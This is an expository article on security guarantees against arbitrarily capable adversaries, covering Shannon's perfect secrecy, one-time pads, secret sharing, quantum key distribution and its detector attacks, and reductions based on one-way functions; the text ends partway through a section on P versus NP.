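# Whether Perfect Security Is Possible Against Arbitrarily Capable Adversaries

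## What security researchers mean by a guarantee

Security researchers can sometimes determine whether a system is secure, occasionally with mathematical certainty, but only after someone has specified who the opponent is and exactly what must not happen. They have no answer to the broader question of whether anything could be secure against every possible opponent, including a state with every computer on Earth or an AI system far more capable than the people who built it. Much of the field's exact vocabulary comes from cryptography, its most mathematical branch.

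### The form of a guarantee

Almost any security guarantee fits one sentence: for all attackers in class A, using interface I, property P holds if assumptions S are true.

- A is the class of attackers: what they know and how much they can compute.
- I is the interface, meaning the places where attackers can touch the system, such as a login page or the keypad of a cash machine.
- P is the security property, the exact thing that must never happen or must always hold.
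- S is everything else that has to be true, for instance that a secret number really was random.

A and I together make up the adversary model. Katz and Lindell's textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* gives a shorter definition for cryptography: a scheme is secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break".

The words "for all attackers" matter most. A model may limit what attackers are able to do, but it doesn't limit how they use those abilities. Katz and Lindell call this the arbitrary adversary principle, and they adopt it because attempts to foresee an attacker's strategy have a long record of failure. The guarantee therefore covers attackers much cleverer than the designer, provided they stay inside A and I. Testing gives nothing comparable, because a tester who tries a thousand attacks and sees them all fail has learned only about those thousand attacks.

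Choosing P is harder than it looks. Katz and Lindell have often asked students what it should mean for encryption to be secure. A common answer is that no attacker can find the key, but a scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted meets that definition. Students then propose that no attacker can recover the message, but a scheme that reveals nine-tenths of an employment contract meets that definition too, and the revealed part may include the salary. Even a scheme that hides every digit of the salary might reveal whether it is above $100,000. Katz and Lindell finally define encryption as secure if an attacker can compute no function of the message from the encrypted text.

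A badly chosen P can also be true of every system, secure or not. *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (Lipton, 2010) describes a team that hoped to prove, within 24 months, a formula they took to mean that their operating system had no leaks. Lipton, a computer scientist, showed that the formula was a theorem of set theory, true of any function, so it held for leaky operating systems too.

### Four grades of security

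Perfect security means that an attacker with unlimited computing power gains no advantage within the model. The idea goes back to Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory. In his 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, he asked what an enemy with "unlimited time and manpower" could learn from an intercepted message. A cipher has perfect secrecy, by his definition, if intercepting a message does not change the probability the enemy assigns to each possible message. An enemy who gave "attack tomorrow" a 30 percent chance before the interception still gives it 30 percent afterward. The one-time pad meets this condition.

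Information-theoretic security is the wider term. It takes in perfect security and also any system that an attacker can beat with some small fixed probability, which no amount of computing will raise. The protection comes from missing information. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, illustrate the point with the three letters XMD, produced by a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another. The original might be "now", "and" or "the". A computer of any size can list the candidates, but nothing in the text tells it which one is right. (Even so, XMD falls short of perfect secrecy. It rules out "all" and "see", because a doubled letter would have shown.)

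Longer messages lose this protection. Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of English under the same kind of cipher usually leave only one sensible reading. Beyond that length, an attacker with enough computing power can usually recover the message from the intercepted text alone. A system has computational security if unlimited computing would break it but the computation needed is too large to be practical. Nearly all everyday encryption is of this kind, and it relies on problems that mathematicians believe are hard but have not proved to be.

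Practical security depends on the resources an attack takes, how likely the defender is to notice it, and how well the defender recovers. Diffie and Hellman give an example from their own time. Wiretapping a telephone was technically awkward and legally dangerous, whereas making a false call was easy, since the person who answered could not tell which phone was calling. Radio was the reverse. Anyone could listen unnoticed, but a person who transmitted false messages risked discovery. These differences affect which attacks people try, but they do not appear in the mathematics of a cipher. Evans and Stolfo write in *The Science of Security* (2011) that the only confident prediction in computer security is usually that a system "will eventually fail when faced with sufficiently motivated attackers".

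These grades do not rank systems by how safe they are in practice, which also depends on how and where they are used. A perfect cipher gives little protection if its key is left on an unlocked desk, and a mediocre lock may be adequate for decades in a building with good guards.

### What "provable" means

"Provable security" means that someone has written a mathematical proof that P follows from the model and S. The term does not specify which grade of security the proof concerns, but in most published work it is computational.

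Some cryptographers who developed provable security dislike the name. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, called it misleading because the central step, choosing a model and a definition, doesn't prove anything. Damgård (2007), in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, wrote that a proof of this kind "never proves security in an absolute sense". It shows that a system is secure in one chosen model if an unproven assumption holds, and the same system may be insecure in another model.

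One of Bellare's theorems shows that a proved guarantee can be far from perfect. It concerns a way of attaching a short tag to each message so that the receiver can detect tampering. The method uses a block cipher, which scrambles data in pieces of a fixed length. Suppose an attacker has seen q tagged messages, each n blocks long, and a block has l binary digits. The theorem caps the attacker's chance of forging a tag on a new message at ε + (3q²n² + 1)/2ˡ, where ε measures any weakness in the cipher itself. If blocks have 64 binary digits and messages have 16 blocks, the second term is roughly 1 in 22,000 after about a million messages. After 268 million it is about 3, so the theorem, though still valid, no longer limits the attacker's chance of success. The danger is real, since Bellare notes a known attack that succeeds once the number of messages reaches about 2 to the power l/2, or some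 four billion here.

Damgård argues that a security proof excludes attacks nobody has thought of. His example is an old standard format for messages encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. An attacker exploited the format's design to break it without breaking RSA. If the designers had been able to prove that any successful attack on the format would also break RSA, this attack would have been impossible within the model. That is a large benefit, but only against attackers who stay inside the model. As Herley and van Oorschot write in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), mathematical proofs "logically constrain theorem pre-conditions, not attackers".

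### What an "arbitrarily capable" attacker can do

The phrase "arbitrarily capable" runs together several powers, and theorists treat them very differently.

Security researchers choose whether to assume that an attacker has unlimited computing power. In information-theoretic work, they do. In computational work, they assume a generous but finite amount, and Katz and Lindell suggest decades of time on a supercomputer as a yardstick.

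Security researchers always assume that attackers have unlimited ingenuity, because "for all attackers" includes every possible strategy. Ingenuity is different from computing power, as Shannon's figures for the letter-swapping cipher show. The cipher has 26! possible keys, a number with 27 digits, so a machine that tried one key every microsecond would need trillions of years to find the right one. But a codebreaker working by hand can count letters and notice doubles to test part of a key at a time, ruling out many keys at once. Shannon estimated that if each round of tests cuts the remaining keys to a tenth, about 130 tests are enough.

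Attackers can have different degrees of access. Diffie and Hellman start with an opponent who only intercepts encrypted text. A stronger opponent also has some of the original messages. A still stronger one can choose messages and see them encrypted. This can happen in practice, since a firm that sends a proposal to a competitor may well cause the competitor to encrypt it for headquarters. Katz and Lindell add an attacker who can also get chosen texts decrypted, except the one under attack. Theorists cannot allow access to everything, because that would include the key, and no secrecy property holds against an attacker who has the key.

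Damgård describes a realistic case between these extremes. An attacker records a network's encrypted traffic, breaks into one computer, reads what it received, and uses that to choose the next one to break into. Intuitively, the attacker learns only the messages sent to the captured computers. But the usual definition of secure encryption assumes a single key that stays secret throughout, and Damgård could neither prove the intuition for ordinary encryption nor find an attack that refuted it.

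Theorists most often leave out an adversary's power over physical surroundings and people, usually by assuming the adversary lacks it. In Shannon's diagram, the key travels by a route "supposedly not interceptible", for example by messenger. Bribing the messenger for the key would violate that assumption, so the attack falls outside the theorem and does not disprove it.

Some theorems guarantee security against attackers with unlimited computing power and ingenuity, but none can do so against an attacker who has all four powers without limit, because that attacker can take the secret from whoever holds it.

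### Kerckhoffs's principle

Researchers also nearly always assume that the attacker knows the full design. In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second, as translated by Petitcolas (2023) in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, is that the system "must not require secrecy" and that an enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Only the key has to stay secret. Shannon later put the same idea as "the enemy knows the system".

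Katz and Lindell defend the principle on practical grounds. A short key is easier to hide than a whole program, which an insider can leak and an outsider can reconstruct by taking a device apart. A key is also much easier to replace if it is exposed. Shannon called the assumption that the enemy knows the system "pessimistic and hence safe", and in the long run realistic, since a designer has to expect the enemy to learn how the system works eventually.

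He also argued that the value of keeping a design secret can be measured, and that it is tiny. If an enemy does not know which of three types of cipher produced a message, the choice of type can be counted as part of the key. That multiplies the possibilities by three, while adding two random binary digits to the key would multiply them by four. Secrecy about the design is worth even less against a very capable opponent, who would excel at working out an unfamiliar design.

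### A four-digit PIN

Suppose a bank draws a card's PIN at random, with every value from 0000 to 9999 equally likely, and the cash machine keeps the card after three wrong entries. The adversaries A are everyone, with no limit on computing power or cleverness. The interface I is the keypad, which allows at most three entries. The property P is that the machine never accepts an attacker's entry. The assumptions S are that the draw was random, that the attacker knows nothing about the PIN, and that the counter works. Under these assumptions, P fails with a probability of at most 3 in 10,000.

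The keypad shows only "wrong" until an attacker succeeds, so any plan amounts to a fixed list of at most three guesses. The bank drew the PIN independently of that list, so the chance that the PIN is on it is at most 3 in 10,000. This limit holds whether the attacker chooses the list by tossing coins or by running every computer on Earth for a century. The PIN check therefore has information-theoretic security with a small fixed probability of failure.

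Small changes to the statement move the number a good deal, even for attackers who never leave the keypad:

- If customers pick their own PINs, the attacker's best chance is the combined share of the three most popular choices. Should those account for 5 percent of customers, the chance is 5 percent.
- If P covers a whole bank and not just one card, a thief with about 2,300 stolen cards has even odds of opening at least one.
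- If the counter returns to zero whenever the owner enters the right PIN, a flatmate who borrows the card every night can make two wrong guesses and put it back. After a year that is 730 guesses and a 7.3 percent chance.

The proof covers only guessing at a keypad that works as designed, so attacks that need little intelligence can still succeed without contradicting it. A camera above the machine can record the PIN as the owner types it. A bribed clerk can issue a second card with a new PIN. If a fault keeps the counter from reaching three, an attacker can try every PIN in less than 14 hours at five seconds a try.

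Katz and Lindell recount that engineers put encryption schemes with sound proofs on smart cards, which are plastic cards that carry a small chip, and that attackers could calculate the key by measuring how the chip's power consumption varied as it worked. Jon Callas's *Security proofs prove non-failproof* (2017), a post to a cryptographers' mailing list, gives the analogy of a lock that nobody can pick, fitted in a glass door through which a reflection shows enough for someone to cut the right key.

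Katz and Lindell do not conclude that the proofs were worthless. Once someone has stated the model, an engineer can see which line the attack got around, and can either rewrite the definition to include power consumption or build a chip that hides it. That adds one more item to the interface. A proof inside the model cannot establish that the list of items is now complete, because that depends on chips, buildings and staff.

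## Proofs that hold against unlimited computing power

A cash machine can hold off an attacker with unlimited computing power because it allows only three guesses. But someone who has copied an encrypted message can test keys against it indefinitely. Shannon proved in 1949 that a cipher can be secure even against unlimited guessing. Diffie (2015) traces the proof to Shannon's confidential 1945 report, which also gave rise to his theory of information.

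### The one-time pad

The one-time pad has perfect secrecy, meaning that an intercepted text leaves the enemy's odds unchanged. Suppose a general will send one of three orders: 0 for retreat, 1 for hold or 2 for attack. The enemy puts the odds at 20, 50 and 30 percent. The general and a commander in the field have already drawn a secret key at random from 0, 1 and 2. The general adds the key to the order, subtracts 3 if the total is 3 or more, and sends the result. The commander reverses the steps. If the enemy intercepts a 1, the order was 0 if the key was 1, 1 if the key was 0, and 2 if the key was 2. The three keys are equally likely, so the enemy's odds remain 20, 50 and 30 percent.

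| Order | Odds before | Key that turns it into 1 | Chance of this order with this key | Odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat (0) | 20% | 1 | 6.7% | 20% |
| Hold (1) | 50% | 0 | 16.7% | 50% |
| Attack (2) | 30% | 2 | 10% | 30% |

The last column divides each chance by their total, one third, and gives the same probabilities the orders had before the interception. The result would be the same if the enemy had intercepted a 0 or a 2. For any order and any intercepted number, exactly one key connects the two, and all keys are equally likely. Every order therefore produces every number with the same probability, so the enemy learns nothing about the order from the number.

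For longer messages, the sender uses a fresh random key digit for each digit of the message. According to Reyzin's *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, Gilbert Vernam patented a version for the telegraph in 1919. Trying every key on a 20-letter message only produces every possible 20-letter text, about 2 × 10²⁸ in all. Unlike with the letter-swapping cipher, longer messages don't help the attacker.

The enemy does learn that the general sent something. Shannon's remedy was to include a blank among the possible messages and send it, encrypted, when there was nothing to report.

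### Why the key must be so long

Shannon also proved that no cipher can have perfect secrecy with fewer keys than messages. *Perfect Secrecy and Statistical Authentication* (Wichs and Dippel, 2017) gives a proof that amounts to trying every key. Suppose the general draws the key from only 0 and 1. An enemy who intercepts a 1 can decrypt it with both keys, get "hold" and "retreat", and lower the probability of an attack from 30 percent to zero. Any cipher with fewer keys than messages has the same weakness, because decrypting an intercepted text with every key cannot produce every message. A message of a million random binary digits therefore needs a key at least as long.

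Accepting slightly less than perfect secrecy hardly reduces the key length needed. If the key is one bit shorter than the message, there are half as many keys as messages. An attacker with unlimited computing power can test a suspected message by checking whether any key would turn it into the intercepted text. The true message always passes, while a wrong one picked at random passes at most half the time.

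Shannon found that because ordinary language is repetitive, the sender can compress a message first and then needs only enough key for the compressed version. The parties still have to deliver all that key in advance by a route the enemy can't read. Shannon thought this worthwhile for correspondence between the highest levels of command, or when only a few messages were possible, such as "yes" and "no".

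### Venona

The proof also requires that the parties never use a key twice. Suppose the general sends two orders with the same key, and the enemy intercepts a 1 and then a 2. Subtracting one from the other cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two orders, which rules out six of the nine possible pairs. With long messages in a real language, an enemy can sometimes recover both texts from such differences.

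The Soviet Union made the mistake of reusing one-time pad pages during the Second World War. Its diplomats, trade officials and spies turned their messages into numbers with a codebook and then added digits from the pads. In early 1942, the center that produced the pads printed duplicates of about 35,000 pages. US Army codebreakers began work on the traffic in 1943, in a project later named Venona, and found the repeated pages by comparing large numbers of messages. They then had to reconstruct the codebooks, and the work continued until 1980.

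The codebreakers read all or part of about 3,000 messages, some of which helped expose Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed atomic bomb secrets to Moscow. They made progress on about half of the 1944 messages from Soviet intelligence in New York, but under 2 percent of those from 1945. They could not decrypt messages encrypted with pages that the Soviets had used only once.

### Detecting forged messages

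A one-time pad does not stop an enemy from altering a message. In the general's cipher, an enemy can change "hold" to "attack" without knowing the key by adding 1 to the encrypted number in transit.

Mark Wegman and Larry Carter used a family of simple functions to authenticate messages in *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality* (1981). In the simplest version, the sender and receiver share two secret random numbers, a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, where p is a prime number. The sender tags the message m with the remainder when a·m + b is divided by p. The receiver does the same calculation and rejects the message if the result differs from the tag.

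Suppose p = 2⁶¹ − 1, which is 2,305,843,009,213,693,951, and the message m is 1,000, an amount in dollars. The secret random keys are a = 1,873,004,592,617,330,482 and b = 402,915,768,331,094,267. The tag is the remainder when a·m + b is divided by p, which is 1,062,984,904,142,088,055. A thief who sees the message and its tag wants to change the amount to 9,000. The right tag for 9,000 is the old tag plus 8,000·a, again keeping the remainder, so the thief needs to know a. The old tag doesn't reveal a, because for every possible a there is exactly one b that would have produced that tag. All p values of a are still equally likely, and since p is prime, each one gives a different tag for 9,000. Whatever tag the thief picks, the chance of being right is 1 in p, about 1 in 2.3 quintillion.

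A forger's odds improve with more attempts but not with more computing power. A receiver that checked a billion forgeries a second for a year would have a 1.4 percent chance of accepting one, so the guarantee depends on how many attempts the interface allows, as it did with the PIN. No scheme can reduce the chance to zero, because a forger can always guess.

If the sender used the same a and b for a second message, the thief could subtract one tag from the other, solve for a, and then forge a tag for any message. Wegman and Carter avoid this by keeping a but using a fresh b for each message.

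Authentication needs a much shorter key than secrecy does. Dodis and Miles (2013), in *One-Time MACs, (XOR)Universal hashing, Weak Keys*, show that Shannon's bound on key length does not apply to it. Their method cuts a long message into pieces and combines them using successive powers of a secret number. By their formula, a one-gigabyte file needs a key of only about 190 bits to keep a forger's chance below 1 in 2⁶¹. Secrecy needs a longer key because an eavesdropper gains something by ruling out even one message, whereas a forger has to guess one particular number. Poly1305, a tag function Daniel Bernstein designed in 2002, works in a similar way, but software usually derives its one-time keys from a single short key, so the protection no longer holds against unlimited computing power.

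### Splitting a secret

These methods depend entirely on the key. A fire can destroy a single copy, and extra copies give a thief more places to look. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

Shamir's alternative uses elementary algebra. Suppose the secret is 4, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random number, say 3, and calculates 4 + 3x for x = 1, 2 and 3, keeping remainders after division by 11. The shares are 7, 10 and 2. Any two people can find the line through their points and read off its value at x = 0, which is 4. Someone who holds only the 7 can't rule out any secret from 0 to 10. If the secret were 0, the random number would have been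 7. If the secret were 1, it would have been 6, and so on through all eleven possibilities, which are equally likely.

To require k people to recover the secret, the owner uses a polynomial with k − 1 random coefficients. Any k points determine the polynomial, while k − 1 points fit every possible secret equally well. The owner can also periodically issue new shares of the same secret, so that a thief who steals one share this year and another next year cannot combine them.

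The attacker may have unlimited computing power, but the scheme fails if the attacker can rob or bribe k people who hold shares. Someone also has to bring the shares together to use the secret. Shamir describes a company's check-signing machine that rebuilds the signature key from three executives' cards and destroys it afterward. Anyone who tampered with that machine could copy the key before it was destroyed.

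### Calculating without revealing the inputs

People can avoid that exposure by calculating on the shares themselves. Suppose five colleagues want to know their total pay without revealing their salaries. Each splits their salary into five shares, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. Everyone then adds up the shares they hold. The five sums are shares of the total, so pooling them reveals the total and nothing else about the individual salaries.

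Multiplication takes more work because multiplying shares gives points on a polynomial of higher degree. If it takes t + 1 shares to recover each of two secrets, it takes 2t + 1 to recover their product. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988), in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation*, found a way for the participants to return the polynomial to its original degree and randomize it again without learning anything from it. Since any computation can be broken into additions and multiplications, n people can compute any function this way, provided every pair has a private line.

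The guarantee depends on how many of them are dishonest:

- If the dishonest participants follow the rules but pool everything they see, they learn nothing extra as long as they number fewer than n/2.
- If they may also lie or stop cooperating, they can neither spoil the result nor learn anything extra as long as they number fewer than n/3.

In a group of ten, that means up to four members who snoop or up to three who lie. David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård independently reached essentially the same results, though with a tiny chance of error.

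Ben-Or and colleagues also proved that these limits are the best possible in their model. For the n/2 limit, they reduce the problem to two people, Alice and Bob, who each hold a secret 0 or 1 and want to learn only whether at least one of them holds a 1. If Bob holds a 1, the answer is "yes" whatever Alice holds, so the conversation must look the same whether she holds a 0 or a 1, or Bob would learn her number. The same is true with the roles reversed. Because each person chooses what to say using only their own number and the conversation so far, the conversation when both hold 0 must then look like the conversation when both hold 1. But the answer is "no" in the first case and "yes" in the second, so no conversation can give them the answer and reveal nothing else.

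Two people can do this calculation with ordinary cryptography if neither has unlimited computing power. Tal Rabin and Ben-Or also showed in 1989 that the n/3 limit on liars can be relaxed to an honest majority if participants can make announcements that everyone hears and will accept a tiny chance of error.

### What nobody can build

Public-key encryption lets strangers send someone secret messages using a key the recipient has published. It can't withstand unlimited computing power. An attacker can run the recipient's key-generating program with every possible random input until it produces the published key, and then read off the matching private key. Diffie and Hellman, who introduced the idea in 1976, pointed out this limit. Two people who share no secret also cannot create one by exchanging ordinary messages if such an attacker hears all of them.

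Bit commitment is also impossible. It is the electronic equivalent of Alice writing a 0 or a 1 on paper, locking it in a safe, and giving Bob the safe while keeping the key. She can no longer change the digit, and he can't read it until she gives him the key. With ordinary messages, one of them can always cheat given enough computing power. If what Alice sent is consistent with both digits, she can search for a way to open it as either, and if it is consistent with only one, Bob can work out which.

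Many researchers hoped that quantum physics would get around this. In *Unconditionally secure quantum bit commitment is impossible*, Mayers recounts that researchers accepted a quantum protocol published in 1993 as secure against unlimited computing power for quite some time, but it was not secure. Lo and Chau (1997), in *Is Quantum Bit Commitment Really Possible?*, explain the flaw with a simpler protocol. To commit to 0, Alice sends Bob a series of photons, each polarized upright or sideways. To commit to 1, she polarizes each photon along one of the two diagonals instead. Bob measures each photon in one of these two settings, chosen at random. When Alice opens the commitment, she states the polarization of every photon, and Bob checks the ones he measured in the matching setting. If she lies about the setting, she has to guess his results for about half of the photons. With 100 photons,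 she would succeed about once in 10¹⁵ tries.

But Alice can cheat perfectly by sending one photon from each of 100 entangled pairs and keeping the other. She waits until it is time to open the commitment, then picks whichever digit she wants and measures her photons in the setting for that digit. From the results, she learns what Bob found. Lo and Chau show that the same strategy works generally. If Bob can learn nothing about the digit from the photons, Alice can always change her commitment by acting only on her own side. If he can learn a little, she still succeeds with very high probability. Earlier proofs failed because they assumed that Alice would make her measurement when the protocol required it.

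*A short impossibility proof of Quantum Bit Commitment* (2009) notes that the old protocols still offered good practical security because the attack was hard to carry out with the technology of the time. Horace Yuen and others have challenged the impossibility theorem since 2000, but it has held up within its model. Mayers believed it also covered protocols that rely on special relativity. *The quantum bit commitment theorem* (Bub, 2000) states it more narrowly, excluding protocols that exploit the limit on signal speed. Adrian Kent had found such a protocol in 1999. Each party stations agents at distant sites, and Alice's agents cannot coordinate a lie faster than light. The agents must keep exchanging messages for as long as the commitment lasts.

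### Quantum key distribution

Quantum physics has been more useful for delivering keys. Quantum key distribution (QKD) uses photons instead of a messenger. In the version Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard proposed in 1984, Alice encodes random digits in photons, choosing the upright or the diagonal setting at random for each. Bob measures each photon in a setting he also chooses at random. They then announce their settings, but not their digits, and keep only the digits for which the settings matched.

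An eavesdropper, Eve, must also choose a setting for each photon. If she measures a photon in the wrong one, she changes it, and Bob gets the wrong digit half the time. Measuring every photon would cause errors in about a quarter of the digits that Alice and Bob keep. If they compare 100 of those digits, Eve's chance of causing no errors is about 3 in 10 trillion. Subtler attacks cause fewer errors but also give Eve less information. Alice and Bob use the error rate to work out the most she could know, then mix and shorten their key until she knows a negligible amount about it.

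Alice and Bob still need to start with a shared secret. Eve could pose as Bob to Alice and as Alice to Bob, so they have to authenticate their announcements. One-time tags can do this with a few hundred secret digits, and each run produces new digits to replace them. QKD therefore turns a short shared key into a long one, which ordinary messages cannot do if Eve has unlimited computing power. Messages encrypted with the long key as a one-time pad have information-theoretic security, but using the key in an ordinary cipher gives only computational security.

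The proof also assumes that Alice and Bob's equipment behaves as described. In 2010, Lars Lydersen, Vadim Makarov and colleagues defeated two commercial QKD systems by shining bright light into their detectors, which then stopped responding to single photons and reacted only to strong pulses. An eavesdropper, Eve, could then measure Alice's photons and send Bob pulses that triggered his detector only when he chose the same setting as she had. Bob would end up with the same digits as Eve and no extra errors, so comparing samples with Alice would not reveal the attack.

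### Removing trust in the equipment

Device-independent QKD is a response to such attacks. *Long-distance device-independent quantum key distribution with standard optics tools* (Ishihara, Brendan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as secure key exchange "without any assumptions on the internal workings of the devices". Alice and Bob test their devices with a game. Each device sits in its own sealed room, receives a random 0 or 1, and answers with 0 or 1. The devices win if their answers match, except when both receive a 1, in which case they win if their answers differ.

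Devices that follow a prepared list of answers win at most three of the four cases, or 75 percent of the time. Winning both cases in which Alice's device receives a 0 would require Bob's two possible answers to be the same, since both must match hers. But when her device receives a 1, her answer must match one of Bob's and differ from the other, so his answers would have to be different. Devices that share entangled particles can win about 85 percent of the time. If the devices reliably win more than 75 percent, they were not reading from a list, so not even a hostile manufacturer could hold a complete copy of the answers. Alice and Bob can calculate from the score how much secret key they can extract.

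This removes many assumptions, but the inputs must still be truly random and the rooms must not leak information. A hidden transmitter in Alice's device could broadcast her key.

The game also tolerates few lost photons, because a rigged device could report as lost the rounds it would otherwise get wrong. Photon-based versions therefore need extremely good detectors. *Long-range photonic device-independent quantum key distribution using SPDC sources and linear optics* (2025) reports that the best overall efficiency in experiments is 82.2 percent, which is high enough to test one of the two designs it analyzes.

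The first experiments used atoms. In 2022, a team at Oxford linked two trapped ions about two meters apart and produced a key of about 95,000 bits in eight hours. A group in Munich entangled two atoms 400 meters apart. Its measurements were good enough to produce a key from an unlimited number of pairs, but the group collected too few to make one.

By early 2026, the distances were much longer. *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms* (2026) reports the creation of 1.2 million entangled pairs of atoms over 11 kilometers of fiber in 624 hours, with an estimated yield of 0.112 secret bits per pair. That comes to about 134,000 bits in 26 days, enough to encrypt roughly 17,000 characters of text with a one-time pad. At 100 kilometers, the experiment showed a positive key rate only under the assumption of an unlimited run. A September experiment, *An asymmetric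 atom-photon architecture for device-independent quantum key distribution over 25 km* (2026), also assumed an unlimited run when calculating its key rate.

### Why security agencies advise against it

In guidance made public in October 2020, the US National Security Agency (NSA) does not recommend quantum key distribution (QKD) for protecting national security systems. In its *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources*, the NSA calls the security of QKD "highly implementation-dependent rather than assured by laws of physics" and lists published attacks on QKD equipment going back to 2001. It also objects that QKD doesn't authenticate the sender and needs dedicated fiber or carefully managed transmitters. Long links often pass through relay stations, where insiders could steal keys. Eavesdropping also interrupts the supply of keys, so an attacker can easily use it to stop communication. The NSA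 prefers newer mathematical ciphers designed to resist quantum computers, which cost less and run on existing equipment.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view and "will not support the use of QKD for government or military applications", according to a passage quoted in an online discussion of the NSA's guidance. French, German, Dutch and Swedish authorities are slightly more open. Their joint *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution* concludes that QKD is currently practical only in some niche uses. Researchers at Terra Quantum, a quantum technology company, argue in *Applicability of QKD* (2023) that the NSA's skepticism is not well justified.

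The agencies' point about authentication is weaker when secrets must last for decades. If Alice and Bob authenticate a QKD session with an ordinary digital signature, the signature only has to hold during the session. An attacker who breaks the signature method ten years later learns nothing about the key. By contrast, an attacker who records a key exchange based on a hard mathematical problem can read the messages whenever someone solves the problem.

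The other objections are harder to answer. Device-independent QKD would deal with faulty or rigged detectors, but it would still need dedicated links, and anyone who could reach the fiber could still cut it.

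## Proofs that depend on unsolved mathematical problems

The mathematical ciphers that the NSA prefers to quantum key distribution offer no protection against unlimited computing power, but a key of 256 binary digits can encrypt enormous amounts of traffic, and two strangers can agree on one over an open line. Designers often justify such encryption with a proof that anyone who broke it could also solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Some widely used ciphers have no such proof, including AES, the standard cipher for bulk data. Cryptographers trust AES because 25 years of attempts to break it have failed.

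### One-way functions

Some calculations are much easier to do than to undo. Anyone with a pencil can multiply the primes 104,729 and 1,299,709 to get 136,117,223,861. Recovering them from the product by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on would take ten thousand divisions, because 104,729 is the ten-thousandth prime. When the primes have about 300 digits each, a computer can still multiply them in microseconds, but no published method could recover them within a lifetime, even with every ordinary computer on Earth.

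A one-way function is a function f for which an efficient program can compute f(x) from x, but every efficient program given f(x), for an x drawn at random, has only a negligible chance of finding x or any other input with the same output. "Efficient" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n². "Negligible" means that as n grows, the chance eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every fixed c. The random draw matters because users pick their keys at random, so a function that was hard to reverse for only one input in a million would protect only one user in a million.

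Cryptographers have proved that any one-way function is enough to build shared-key encryption, message tags and digital signatures, but nobody has proved that a one-way function exists. Rafael Pass, a theoretical computer scientist, calls this question "really the most important problem" in MIT Technology Review's *Inside the quest for unbreakable encryption* (2023).

### Turning a forger into a solver

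A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can attach to a message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. In 1979 Leslie Lamport published a way to sign one message using any one-way function f. Suppose the message has 256 binary digits. Alice draws 512 random secrets, one for 0 and one for 1 at each position. She calculates f of each secret and publishes the 512 results. To sign, she reveals the secret that matches each digit of her message. Anyone can then apply f to the revealed secrets and compare the results with those she published.

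To sign a different message, a forger needs at least one secret that Alice did not reveal. The proof that forgery is hard shows how to turn any successful forger into a program that reverses f. Suppose the forger succeeds with probability ε. Bob has a number y and wants an input that f turns into y.

1. Bob draws secrets and calculates 512 results, as Alice would. He then picks one of the 512 places at random and puts y there instead.
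2. He shows the forger the results. They look just like Alice's, because y also came from a random input.
3. The forger asks him to sign a message. Half the time this calls for the secret behind y, which Bob doesn't have, and he gives up. Otherwise he signs.
4. The forger produces a signature on a different message. The two messages differ in at least one position, so the forgery contains at least one secret Bob did not reveal. There are 256 unrevealed places, and y is equally likely to be in any of them. The chance that the forgery contains an input for y is therefore at least 1 in 256.

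Bob succeeds with probability at least ε/512. If nobody can reverse f with probability above δ in about the same time, no forger can succeed with probability above 512δ. Cryptographers call this kind of argument a reduction. Bob never looks at how the forger works, so the proof covers forgery methods that nobody has invented yet.

### How many bits a proof loses

The factor of 512 matters in practice because it reduces the security that the proof guarantees. A scheme has k bits of security if an attacker who takes t steps succeeds with probability at most t/2ᵏ, so a reliable attack needs about 2ᵏ steps. Since 512 is 2⁹, if f has 128 bits of security, the proof guarantees 119 bits for the signature.

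If a billion people, about 2³⁰, use the scheme and the forger will imitate any of them, Bob must also guess which person the forger will choose, so the guarantee falls by another 30 bits to 89. The machines that mine Bitcoin perform roughly 2⁷⁰ simple calculations a second, so they would need about nine billion years to perform 2¹²⁸ calculations and about a week to perform 2⁸⁹.

This loss reflects a real attack. An attacker can compute f on random guesses and compare each result with everything all the users have published. Each guess tests about 2³⁸ unrevealed secrets at once, so about 2⁹⁰ guesses are enough. Designers prevent the attack by mixing the user's identity and the position into f, so that each guess tests only one secret.

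In other cases, nobody knows whether the loss is real. A common way to sign with RSA first applies a hash function, which scrambles a message of any length into a short number. Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proved that forging such a signature is as hard as breaking RSA, but their solver has to guess which of the forger's hash calculations will lead to the forgery. In 2000 Jean-Sébastien Coron improved the proof so that the loss depends only on how many signatures the victim has issued.

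| Scheme | Strength of the hard problem | Loss in the proof | Guaranteed strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time signature, one user | 128 bits | 9 bits | 119 bits |
| One-time signature, a billion users | 128 bits | 39 bits | 89 bits |
| RSA signature, forger makes 2⁶⁰ hash calculations | 112 bits | 60 bits | 52 bits |
| RSA signature, Coron's proof, 2³⁰ signatures | 112 bits | 30 bits | 82 bits |

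The RSA rows assume a key of 2,048 binary digits, a common size. A single graphics chip can make 2⁵² hash calculations within a week, so the third row guarantees almost nothing. Yet nobody has found a faster way to forge these signatures than factoring the key. For the older proof to guarantee the full 112 bits, an engineer would need an RSA problem of 172 bits, and so a key more than twice as long. Most engineers have ignored the loss.

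### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

An attacker with unlimited computing power can reverse f by trying every possible input until one gives the right output. Lamport's proof is still correct in that case, but it shows only that forging a signature is about as hard as reversing f, which is easy for this attacker.

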